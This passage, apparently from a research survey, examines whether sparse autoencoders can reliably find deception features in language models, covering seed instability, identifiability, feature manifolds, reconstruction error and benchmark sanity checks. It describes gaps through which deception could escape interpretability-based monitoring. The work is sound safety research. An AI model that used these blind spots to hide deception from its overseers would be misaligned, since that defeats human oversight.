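Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both runs used the same text in the same order, and only the random seed for the initial weights differed. Latents come in no particular order, so they matched them across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent with exactly one counterpart to maximize the pairs' average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same counterpart both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

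By this test, the two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, shared 30%. Training more dictionaries on Pythia only slowly raised the share of latents with a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That is about 11,500 latents per run, or over 100,000 across the nine runs. Many of these latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the latent paired with it in another run had a similarity of only about 0.10.

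Runs may find different features because the model has far more than any dictionary can hold, and each run picks up a different sample. Pooling enough runs would then eventually recover the whole list, including any form of deception that a single run had missed. Another possibility is that the model has no fixed list of features, and each run divides the same activations in its own way. Paulo and Belrose's data are slight evidence against a list that pooling could exhaust, because the best-fitting curve for the share of latents found in only one run levels off above zero as runs are added, though nine seeds are few to extrapolate from. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than an exhaustive list of the features the model uses.

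Some of the disagreement comes from the training settings rather than the model. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap, while more latents or more active latents reduced it. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found an even stronger effect of sparsity. They trained TopK dictionaries on a smaller Pythia model with three seeds each, and called a latent stable if both other runs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The share of stable latents was 64% with 64 active latents per token, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. With 256, most latents hardly ever fired, but only about 16% of the rest were stable. Peng and colleagues' results would suggest raising the number of active latents to recover a general latent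 for deception, but another run may not reproduce the resulting dictionary.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary is reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference's reconstruction, but only 2% of the latents strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

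### When two latents are the same

All these percentages depend on the rule for matching latents. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares three rules. Two latents might match because they have similar decoder directions, fire on the same text, or change the model's output in similar ways when removed. The paper proves that two latents can have the same direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together, even if they come from dictionaries that both rebuild every activation perfectly.

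The effect on the output depends on both. If the rest of the model were linear, the similarity of two latents' effects would be

$$s_{\text{effect}}(j,k) = s_{\text{firing}}(j,k)\,\cos(J d_j,\, J d_k),$$

where the matrix $J$ converts a change in the activation into a change in the output. Since a cosine is at most 1, two latents that rarely fire together could not have similar effects by this measure, whatever their directions. Real models are not linear, so the formula holds only approximately and for small changes.

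The rule for matching latents matters when an investigator merges deception latents from several runs. Suppose one dictionary has a latent for lies in court and another has one for lies in a marriage, and both point along a single deception direction that the model uses everywhere. An investigator who matches latents by direction would count these two as duplicates and delete one, whereas one who matches them by firing would find no overlap and conclude that deleting either would leave a gap.

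The rules may conflict less in practice than they could in theory. Lim and colleagues checked whether their stable latents fired on the same tokens as their matches. With 64 or 128 active latents, the median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best. The 0.7 rule therefore found real counterparts in those dictionaries, though the check covered only latents that passed the rule.

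Suvorikova and colleagues also treat the yes-or-no question as a matter of degree. They give each latent a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activity. A method called optimal transport then moves the weights of one dictionary onto the latents of the other, favoring moves between latents that fire together to give the best match overall. In dictionaries for a tiny model trained on children's stories, one pair of latents both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method moved 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's weight. The first latent is roughly a part of the second, so counting them as one feature or as two would be arbitrary.

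The same method shows where dictionaries disagree. Across six combinations of model and width, the least active latents together held about 10% of the activity but accounted for 28% to 40% of the total measured disagreement.

### What would make the answer unique

More data may not settle which dictionary is right, because different sets of concepts can produce exactly the same activations. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose we observe only two activations, $u$ and $v$, each half the time. One theory is that there are two equally common concepts, one that always produces $u$ and one that always produces $v$. Another is that concept $a$ is present three-quarters of the time and produces $u$ in two-thirds of those cases and $v$ in the others, while concept $b$ is present the rest of the time and always produces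 $v$. Under both theories, $u$ appears half the time, since $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac12$. But $v$ identifies the concept with certainty only under the first theory; under the second, $a$ and $b$ are equally likely when $v$ appears. No amount of data can decide between the theories without a further assumption about how concepts produce activations.

A method is identifiable if its assumptions leave only one answer. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) adapt this idea to SAEs by treating a design as nearly identifiable if any two runs on unlimited data produce nearly the same directions, and nearly the same strengths on every input, apart from the order and signs of the latents. They consider this a minimum requirement for some uses, since two conflicting accounts of a model's mechanism cannot both be right. But near-identifiability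 would not prove that the latents match what the model uses, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

One of their theorems shows that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can use the same directions and rebuild the activations equally well while activating different latents. If four directions lie in one plane, for example, more than one pair of them can be combined to reach the same point. Two teams could therefore have identical lists of deception directions but disagree about when the model was deceiving someone.

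Nelson and colleagues also prove that an SAE is nearly identifiable if its reconstruction error is low, the latents it uses together are close to perpendicular, and those latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations. The researchers therefore let latents take negative strengths, penalised overlap between directions, and used an encoder that works in several steps. On artificial data made from 4,096 random directions, these changes raised the average similarity between matched directions from 0.61 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.999, and the overlap between the sets of active latents from 11% to 99.7%.

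Results on Pythia 160M were much weaker. The full method rebuilt activations best, but its directions had an average similarity of 0.80 and its active sets overlapped by 38%, both slightly worse than for TopK. Allowing negative strengths without the other changes scored highest on both measures, with 0.87 and 63%. Nelson and colleagues think the main remaining obstacle is that training fails to reach the best solution. It may also be that a real model's activations, unlike the artificial data, are not sums of separate directions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will eventually find the same latents as one trained on all of it, but their theory has a similar limit because the proof depends on assuming identifiability.

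### Features without a fixed number of parts

The days of the week form a cycle, and models appear to represent them as one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the days lie around a loop, with neighbouring days next to each other. Activations for colours, temperatures and ages also form smooth shapes. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output changed gradually too, so the model seems to use the shape. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold, or a multi-dimensional feature.

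A circle needs only two directions, because a point at angle $\theta$ is $\cos\theta\, w_1 + \sin\theta\, w_2$. An SAE may nevertheless use many more latents for it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that 4, 8 or 24 latents would each divide it into arcs, with each latent firing on its own stretch. This is called tiling, and the L1 penalty explains why it pays. Suppose $n$ latents have evenly spaced directions of length 1, and the two nearest ones rebuild each point exactly. Their strengths then add up, on average, to

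$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n},$$

which is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. Extra latents keep lowering the penalty, by less and less. All three dictionaries cover the whole circle, so the number of latents reflects how many the SAE had available and not how many parts the circle has.

Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem does not apply here, because it requires every combination of features to occur, and nothing can be at two opposite points of a circle at once. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds could explain much of the disagreement between seeds, since many different sets of latents can tile a shape equally well. For example, two runs might each place eight latents evenly around a circle, with one set shifted by half a step. Each latent would have a similarity of 0.92 to its nearest counterpart and count as a match under the 0.7 rule, although the two would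 fire on somewhat different arcs. In a shape with more dimensions, the directions from two runs can be much further apart, which could leave most latents without a match.

Tiling might also use up latents that could have gone to rare features. Michaud and colleagues treat the latents as a budget. If feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and has $n_i$ latents, training minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

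where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on that feature. A feature with a single direction and a fixed strength needs one latent, and if all features were like this, the most common ones would get latents first, in line with the frequency rule. On a manifold, the loss may fall slowly, like $n^{-\beta}$. Suppose the frequencies fall like $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features with any latent at all grows only as

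$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, a dictionary ten times as wide finds about six times as many features. The effect can be severe even if only one feature is a manifold. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were simple directions, a dictionary with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Suppose a common manifold appears on one token in ten, and a rare kind of deception on one in ten million. The manifold is then a million times as frequent, so another latent for it lowers the average loss more than a new latent for the deception would, as long as its benefit per occurrence is more than a millionth as large.

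Michaud and colleagues do not know whether this happens in real models, because nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$. When they also varied the points' distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents early on. If real manifolds vary in this way, they may not cause the problem.

Bhalla and colleagues found tiling in real dictionaries when they trained five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B. Some latents were selective for particular days of the week. Most of the SAEs had latents for the final digit of a year, which fired every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade. Rebuilding a manifold took many more latents than it has dimensions, and those latents were partly redundant. This is evidence of fragmentation, though not of the extreme waste in the simulation.

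### What a complete list for deception would be

If deception is a single feature with its own direction, a complete list needs one entry for it, plus one for each special kind of deception that has its own feature. Dictionaries trained with different seeds may differ, and absorption may split the direction across several latents, but there is still a correct list, and a dictionary either contains the feature or doesn't.

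Deception could instead be a region in which lies vary gradually, for example in how much of a statement is false or how much harm it does. A complete list would then be any set of latents that together cover the region. One investigator might cover it with 5 latents and another with 40, and neither count would be the number of deception features in the model.

Two of the manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues describe are abstract enough to be relevant to deception, though none is made up of kinds of lie. The researchers searched one dictionary for groups of latents that fire together more or less often than their individual rates would predict. One group represented political bias. Another, which they had not expected, represented how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. A model can therefore represent an abstract property as a matter of degree, and a dictionary can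 spread it over several latents. Whether this is true of deception is an open question.

The model might also have no feature for deception and work it out from more general ones, such as what another person believes, whether a statement is false, and what the speaker intends. A complete list of these features would have three entries, and none of their labels would have to mention deception. But the list would not be enough to recognise deception. A passage in which a teacher tries to correct pupils who think the Sun circles the Earth could activate all three features, even though the teacher isn't deceiving anybody. In a lie, the three are connected because the speaker intends the listener to believe the false statement. An investigator would have to find out how the model represents that connection, and the strengths of the three latents on one token may not show it.

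Templeton and colleagues' experiment with the forgotten word is consistent with this view, since raising a general latent, such as the one for inner conflict, was enough to make Claude's answer truthful. But this is weak evidence, because general latents could have this effect even if the model also had a dedicated feature for deception. The answer may also differ between kinds of deception. A model could have a feature for phishing emails, which are common and stereotyped, and still have to combine general features to produce an unusual lie.

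### Covering a region without counting its parts

Unstable latents would be less of a problem if they spanned the same subspace (the set of all points that combinations of their directions can reach) in every training run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that they often do. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated, for each latent, how often a similar direction reappeared in the other runs. Many latents reappeared almost every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between. The latents that almost never reappeared still spanned nearly the same subspace from one run to another. In artificial data where the true features occupied few dimensions, SAEs likewise recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

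On this view, an investigator could try to cover deception as a region and give up on counting its members. Let $x_R$ be the part of an activation that lies in the region, measured from its average, and let $\hat{x}_{R,S}$ be the part that a chosen set of latents $S$ rebuilds. Coverage could then be

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x_R - \hat{x}_{R,S}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x_R\|^2},$$

with the averages taken over deceptive text. Bhalla and colleagues use a similar measure for their manifolds. Two tilings with different numbers of latents can both score close to 1. A low score would reveal that latents outside the set supply part of the region, as an absorbing latent for bank messages would.

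Gerasimov and colleagues' evidence does not yet justify doing this for one concept. Their subspace is the joint span of all the unstable latents, and its effective dimension is about 60% of the whole activation space's. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace that large. This subspace recurs, but the much smaller region for deception might not. Computing the coverage score also requires knowing the region beforehand, just as adding up contributions along a deception direction requires knowing the direction.

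A region also contains more than the concept. All seven days of the week lie in one plane, so a large activation in that plane indicates that some day is involved but not which one. If honesty and deception lie at opposite ends of one region, both produce large activations there, and removing the region to remove deception would also remove the model's representation of honesty. A monitor would have to track where activations fall within the region, and a list of latents that span the region would not provide those positions.

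Not all latents are interchangeable members of a region. Lim and colleagues' matched latents fired on the same tokens, which is hard to explain if each run had only found some nearby direction in a shared subspace. Their result is about stable latents and Gerasimov and colleagues' is about unstable ones, so both can be right. A dictionary may contain some latents that we can sensibly count individually and others that we can only treat as a group.

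A general latent for deception has a fair chance of being stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries, the stable latents more often represented phrases and broader meanings, while the unstable ones more often responded to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing unstable latents damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. But they averaged the damage over ordinary text, where a latent for a rare lie would have almost no effect on the result. The unstable latents also fired less than half as often as the stable ones.

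This is a problem for the obvious remedy, which is to pool several runs and keep the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries this way, removing near-duplicates and selecting the most reproducible directions. After brief further training, the dictionaries rebuilt activations almost as well as ordinary ones. An investigator who did the same for deception would have better reason to trust each latent on the list. But they would also discard the latents that appeared in only one run, which could easily include one for a rare form of deception.

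## What the reconstruction leaves out

Even a dictionary that came out the same in every training run would not rebuild activations exactly. The part it fails to rebuild is the reconstruction error,

$$e = x - \hat{x},$$

which researchers also call the SAE's dark matter. If a model's deception feature were entirely in this remainder, no list of latents could include it, however thorough the search.

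The usual measure of the error's size is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU),

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a dictionary that does no better than returning the average every time. The explained variance is 1 minus this fraction. Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet each explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% was in the error.

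Researchers can also replace the activation with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with their dictionary of 16 million latents, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on an older scale, where 0% is the model's performance with all of the layer's activations set to zero. Setting them to zero damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

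### A floor under the error

Wider dictionaries leave less out, but the error may never shrink to nothing. Gao and colleagues found that a formula for the error fitted their measurements much better if it included a constant that no increase in width removes. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same pattern in the Gemma Scope dictionaries. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, and with $n$ for the dictionary's width, Shi and colleagues give the fit as

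$$\text{FVU} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}.$$

| Width | FVU from the fit | Part above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.125 |
| 131,072 | 0.25 | 0.065 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.22 | 0.033 |
| 1 billion | 0.19 | 0.004 |

Part of the reconstruction error shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, and the rest is constant. Halving the part that shrinks takes a dictionary about nine times as wide. By a million latents, most of that part is gone, and the constant part makes up 85% of the remaining error.

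The floor of 0.186 is an extrapolation beyond any measured width. Shi and colleagues stress that it is not a proven limit, and that the known theory of superposition does not imply one. It may also depend on how the dictionary was trained. All the dictionaries in the fit had about 60 active latents per token, but in Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, the constant falls from about 0.20 with 32 active latents to about 0.16 with 512.

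Gao and colleagues suggested that unstructured noise in the activations might cause the floor. To see how noise behaves, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian data. Making those SAEs ten times as wide would cut the error by only about 9%, compared with about 45% for SAEs trained on GPT-2 activations. A safety team could ignore the floor if it were pure noise, but if it contained something the model uses, a complete list of deception latents might be impossible at any width.

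### Splitting the error into three parts

Engels and colleagues tried to find out what the error consists of. Their method relies on a difference between a missing feature and a mistake by the SAE. Suppose an activation is $x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2$, where the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the dictionary has a latent for $w_1$ only. The error is then

$$e = f_2 w_2 = (w_2 \cdot x)\, w_2,$$

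which is a linear function of the activation. Now suppose the latent for $w_1$ is a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.5. When $f_1$ is 0.4, the latent stays silent and leaves an error of 0.4 along $w_1$. When $f_1$ is 3, it leaves none. No linear function of the activation behaves like this. A linear formula should therefore predict much of the error that comes from missing features and much less of the error that the SAE introduces itself.

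They estimated the parts as follows:

1. They fitted a linear map from activations to errors on 150,000 tokens and tested it on about 97,000 others. They call the part of the error that the map predicts linear error, and the remainder nonlinear error.
2. They repeated this for dictionaries of different widths with about the same L0. In the middle layers they studied, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the width grew, while the linear error shrank.
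3. They fitted a curve to the total error. They attribute the part that further widening would remove to absent features, meaning features that a wider dictionary would learn. Some linear error remains even at the curve's floor.

For the Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 16,384 latents, the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal. Combined with the fit, this splits its FVU of 0.31 into roughly 0.155 from nonlinear error, 0.125 from absent features, and 0.03 from linear error that would persist at any width. By the same estimate, absent features would contribute about 0.03 at a million latents, and the other two parts would stay the same.

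Across dictionaries, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, averaged over coordinates. It explained less for wider dictionaries, as one would expect if they miss fewer features.

Engels and colleagues tested the method on artificial activations made from a dictionary's own latents, hiding some latents and adding known amounts of noise. The estimates closely matched the true amounts. The test failed when they built the activations from random directions instead, so the method depends on how real latents are arranged. Shi and colleagues add that predicting an error is not the same as identifying a feature, and that the unpredictable remainder may have several causes.

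Further experiments supported treating the linear and nonlinear errors as different. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for SAEs trained on the linear error. Their latents were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. Each error worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear error is not simply noise that has no effect on the model's output.

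Engels and colleagues then tried to reduce the nonlinear error. They kept the dictionary's directions and replaced its encoder with a slower method that searches for a good combination of latents on each token. This cut the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Using the output of SAEs at earlier points in the network worked somewhat better but accounted for at most about 10% of the total error.

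In a token-by-token comparison of errors, larger dictionaries usually did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so adding latents does not improve reconstruction equally for all tokens. If deceptive passages were among the difficult ones, the average error could fall without any improvement on those passages.

The dictionary could be missing a deception feature that has its own direction, and a wider dictionary might then learn it. If the dictionary already has a latent for the feature, but that latent doesn't activate when the feature is weak, the missed activity would mostly be nonlinear error, and widening the dictionary might not help.

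### Total variance and a single concept

Like the training loss, the FVU is an average, so a rare concept makes almost no difference to it. Suppose a deception feature is present on a share $p$ of tokens and, when present, adds a component with squared length $a^2$ to the activation. For a rare feature, its share of the total variance is about

$$\frac{p\,a^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}.$$

If the feature occurs on one token in ten million, and $a^2$ is a tenth of the average squared distance in the denominator, it accounts for one part in 100 million of the variance, even though it would be a prominent part of the activations where it occurs. A dictionary could go from missing the feature to capturing it perfectly, and its FVU would still be 0.22 at the precision papers report. Thousands of features this rare could also be missing even if the fit attributed almost none of the error to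 absent features.

At the other extreme, one very strong component can dominate the total variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examines the unusually large values that many language models produce in a few coordinates, often on particular tokens such as the first. Earlier research links these values to how models direct attention, and they may depend little on the text's meaning. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, a single direction, the first principal component, accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

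If that direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the FVU is a weighted average of the error along it and the error everywhere else:

$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

SAEs rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly, so that direction adds very little to the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The FVU therefore understates the error in the other directions by a factor of about $1/(1 - w_1)$, where $w_1$ is the dominant direction's share of the total variance. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The FVU understated that error by a factor of about 890.

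The dominant direction can also mislead an investigator who selects latents by their effect on the model. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much zeroing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. In each run, a different set of latents combined to form the dominant direction, and their other components cancelled out. Zeroing one latent broke this cancellation and worsened the model's predictions, which made the latent look important.

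One remedy is to subtract the dominant component before training and add it back to the SAE's output. With this change, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents in the affected models had a counterpart in another run. The error in the remaining directions fell by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% for the other models.

The size of this problem varies widely among public dictionaries. In Gemma Scope, which Engels and colleagues used, the error outside the dominant direction is only a few percent larger than the usual score suggests, so the problem hardly affects their results. The error is about twice what the score suggests in Gemma Scope 2, its successor, and about 99 times in the Qwen Scope dictionaries, although almost all of the Qwen Scope gap disappears after removing the 0.8% of activations with extreme values. The corrected score summarizes a dictionary better, but it is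 still an average over every concept in the text, so it can't show whether any of the missing 33% relates to deception.

### A small component with a large effect

Even a separate FVU for deception might not measure what a safety team cares about, because a component's variance can poorly predict its effect on behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study from Anthropic, provides an example. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, the researchers computed a direction from how strongly small changes in the activation affect the chance of the model producing that word, immediately or later. Combinations of a few of these directions form what they call the J-space.

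Researchers made a vector for each of many concepts by asking the model to talk about the concept and subtracting the average for a hundred other concepts. They then split each vector into its best reconstruction from 16 of the word directions, called the J-space part, and the remainder. According to Shi and colleagues' account of the study, the J-space part typically held 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

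The researchers tested each part by swapping it between two concepts while the model was naming a member of a category. Swapping the J-space part put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping everything else, which accounted for well over 90% of the variance, did so in only 5%.

A dictionary could rebuild all of a deception vector except a component like this. Its FVU for deception would be only about 0.07, but it would miss the part that influences what the model says. It is unknown whether real dictionaries do this. The study found that few latents point along the J-space, but as Shi and colleagues note, it did not test how well an SAE's full reconstruction preserves that space.

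The researchers chose the word directions for their influence on the output, so a large effect on which word the model names is partly to be expected. They describe the choice of 16 directions as somewhat arbitrary. The model is proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication. Anthropic says in its summary that the J-space is not involved in much of what a model does, such as speaking fluently or recalling simple facts. A lie that takes planning might depend on the J-space more than a stock phrase from a phishing email would, but the swapping experiment did not involve either kind of lie.

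An SAE can also use many latents for a direction that has little effect on the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues on the direction in which activations varied most at one point in a network. Changing the activation along this direction affected the model's behaviour only at the first position in the text. An ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to it, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

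Engels and colleagues found that errors do harm in proportion to their size, which is compatible with these results. Their finding is an average over ordinary text for two large parts of the error, so a small component could still matter a great deal to one kind of behaviour.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's mixed dictionary had a lower reconstruction error than the correct one, so a low error is not evidence that the latents match the model's features. Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case of a dictionary of unlimited width, which could have a latent for every point in the activation space. It could rebuild each activation perfectly with one active latent, but its latents would reveal no structure.

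Ordinary dictionaries can fail in a similar way. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each direction was present on 0.625% of inputs, so an average of 20 were present at once. They gave the SAEs favorable settings that matched the data, with 3,200 latents and an average of 20 active. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8.

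The JumpReLU, Matryoshka, and BatchTopK designs each explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs instead of the number on each one, found 3 of the 3,200. An ordinary TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for every input leaves training less room to settle on other solutions.

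This was a hard test because the directions were so crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.1 or −0.1. When 20 features are present at once, interference from the others in a reading of one feature's strength is nearly half as large as a typical feature. Real models may be less crowded or better organised. But TopK's success shows that the directions could be found, and the other three designs' failure did not show in their explained variance.

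Korznikov and colleagues then gave the features different frequencies, from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Dictionaries with the same explained variance therefore differed about fivefold in how many features they contained. The features in these experiments occurred independently of one another, so the experiments leave out the correlations that cause absorption and hedging.

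A count based on each feature's nearest latent can also be too high, since two features might share one latent. *SynthSAEBench* avoids this with one-to-one matching. As with latents from two training runs, a feature and a latent can have similar directions without being active on the same inputs. In an artificial test that Shi and colleagues describe, 22 features each had a latent with a similarity above 0.90. In a well-trained dictionary, two of those latents never fired when their feature was present. In a deliberately degraded dictionary, up to 17 never did.

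### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained with some parts fixed at random values. If a score measures how well an SAE has learned a model's features, the partly random SAEs should score much lower.

They used three kinds of control. The first has a random decoder, with directions drawn to match the overall spread of real activations. Only the rest of the SAE is trained. The second has a random encoder. In the third, the decoder directions can move during training but must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

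| Dictionary | Explained variance | Accuracy of the best single latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The second column of scores measures how well a single latent detects a labelled property of text, such as its sentiment. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. Labels also predicted when latents would fire almost as accurately for the SAE whose decoder was kept near its random start (0.88) as for the fully trained SAE (0.90).

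Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a labelled property by chance. An investigator who finds a latent that separates honest from deceptive transcripts should therefore check how well the best latent in a random dictionary separates them.

But the controls are only partly random, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still contain a good deal of a real feature. If the start $r$ is perpendicular to the feature's direction $w$, then $0.8r + 0.6w$ is allowed, and its similarity to the feature is 0.6. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which permits a similarity of only 0.31 to such a feature, the explained variance fell to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68. The accuracy of the best single latent hardly changed,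 from 0.66 to 0.64. Shi and colleagues also point out that every control still trains some of its weights.

Fully trained SAEs also beat the controls more often than the headline comparison suggests. Across 30 comparisons, they had significantly higher explained variance every time, higher single-latent accuracy 21 times, and higher editing scores 20 times. Shi and colleagues also report that a random decoder did much worse than trained ones on a different test, in which researchers use a few latents to control which person's name a model fills in. So SAEs do learn something about the model from training, and some tests can detect it. But a good score is weak evidence about any particular latent if random dictionaries score nearly as well on the same test.

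### Whether deception is in the error

A hypothetical dictionary could have an FVU of 0.05 but no latent for the model's own deception, which is too rare to affect the total error. Another dictionary for the same model could have an FVU of 0.30, mostly because it misses noise and formatting details, but include a latent that fires whenever the model deceives somebody. The second is much better for finding features related to deception, but anyone who compared the two by reconstruction error would choose the first.

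We can't tell from the size of the reconstruction error whether deception features are missing. Even if $\hat{x}$ matched the original activation perfectly, the deception direction could still be spread across latents with unrelated labels, as happens in feature absorption.

Measuring the reconstruction error on deceptive text alone would be more informative than measuring it on all text, because frequent, unrelated text would no longer dominate the result. It would need a comparison with honest text of the same kind, since a transcript full of computer code might have a high error whether or not the model was lying in it. A clear difference might mean that the dictionary lacks a deception feature, or only that it poorly reconstructs the long, evasive sentences that go with deception. A probe trained on the error itself is a more direct test. If it can distinguish deceptive text from honest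 text of the same kind, the dictionary has left out something related to deception, however small the total error is.

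## Finding the relevant latents within a trained dictionary

Even if a dictionary contains a latent for every one of a model's deception features, investigators still have to find those latents. Spending one minute on each of 65,536 latents would take nearly 1,100 hours, so investigators first narrow the candidates by searching the labels, comparing activity on different inputs, looking up latents with similar directions, or measuring effects on behaviour. Each of these methods can miss latents that another would find.

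### Searching the labels

To search by description, an investigator chooses words such as "deception" and "dishonesty", looks for them in the machine-written labels, reads the text that activates each matching latent, and discards the latents that don't fit. This takes minutes, but it misses latents whose labels use different words, like the one for inner conflict in the forgotten-word experiment.

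Searching labels also cannot find latents that have no label. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which studies models trained to have unusual behaviours, measures the share of the most active latents that is relevant to each behaviour. It excludes latents with empty or missing labels from both the relevant latents and the total. This is reasonable when comparing models, but an investigator who measured search recall this way could never count an unlabelled latent as missed.

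It is also hard to tell whether the labels that do match are accurate. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes the usual test in SAEBench, which draws latents at random and has a language model label them. The score reflects how accurate a typical label in the dictionary is. If only 30 of 65,536 labels concern deception, a random sample of 1,000 will probably contain none of them, so all 30 could be wrong without affecting the score.

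### Comparing deceptive and honest text

A second method ignores the labels at first. The investigator collects deceptive and honest text, records each latent's average strength on both, and ranks the latents by the difference,

$$\Delta_i = \bar z_i^{\,\text{deceptive}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{honest}} .$$

The investigator then reads about the top-ranked latents. *The Model Organism Lottery* keeps the top 150 when comparing a fine-tuned model with the original this way.

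A cut-off like this tends to exclude latents for unusual lies. Suppose one latent fires at strength 2 on 60% of the deceptive texts and 50% of the honest ones, so the difference in its mean activation is 0.2. Another fires at strength 5 on 2% of the deceptive texts and never on the honest ones. Its difference is only 0.1, so it ranks below the first.

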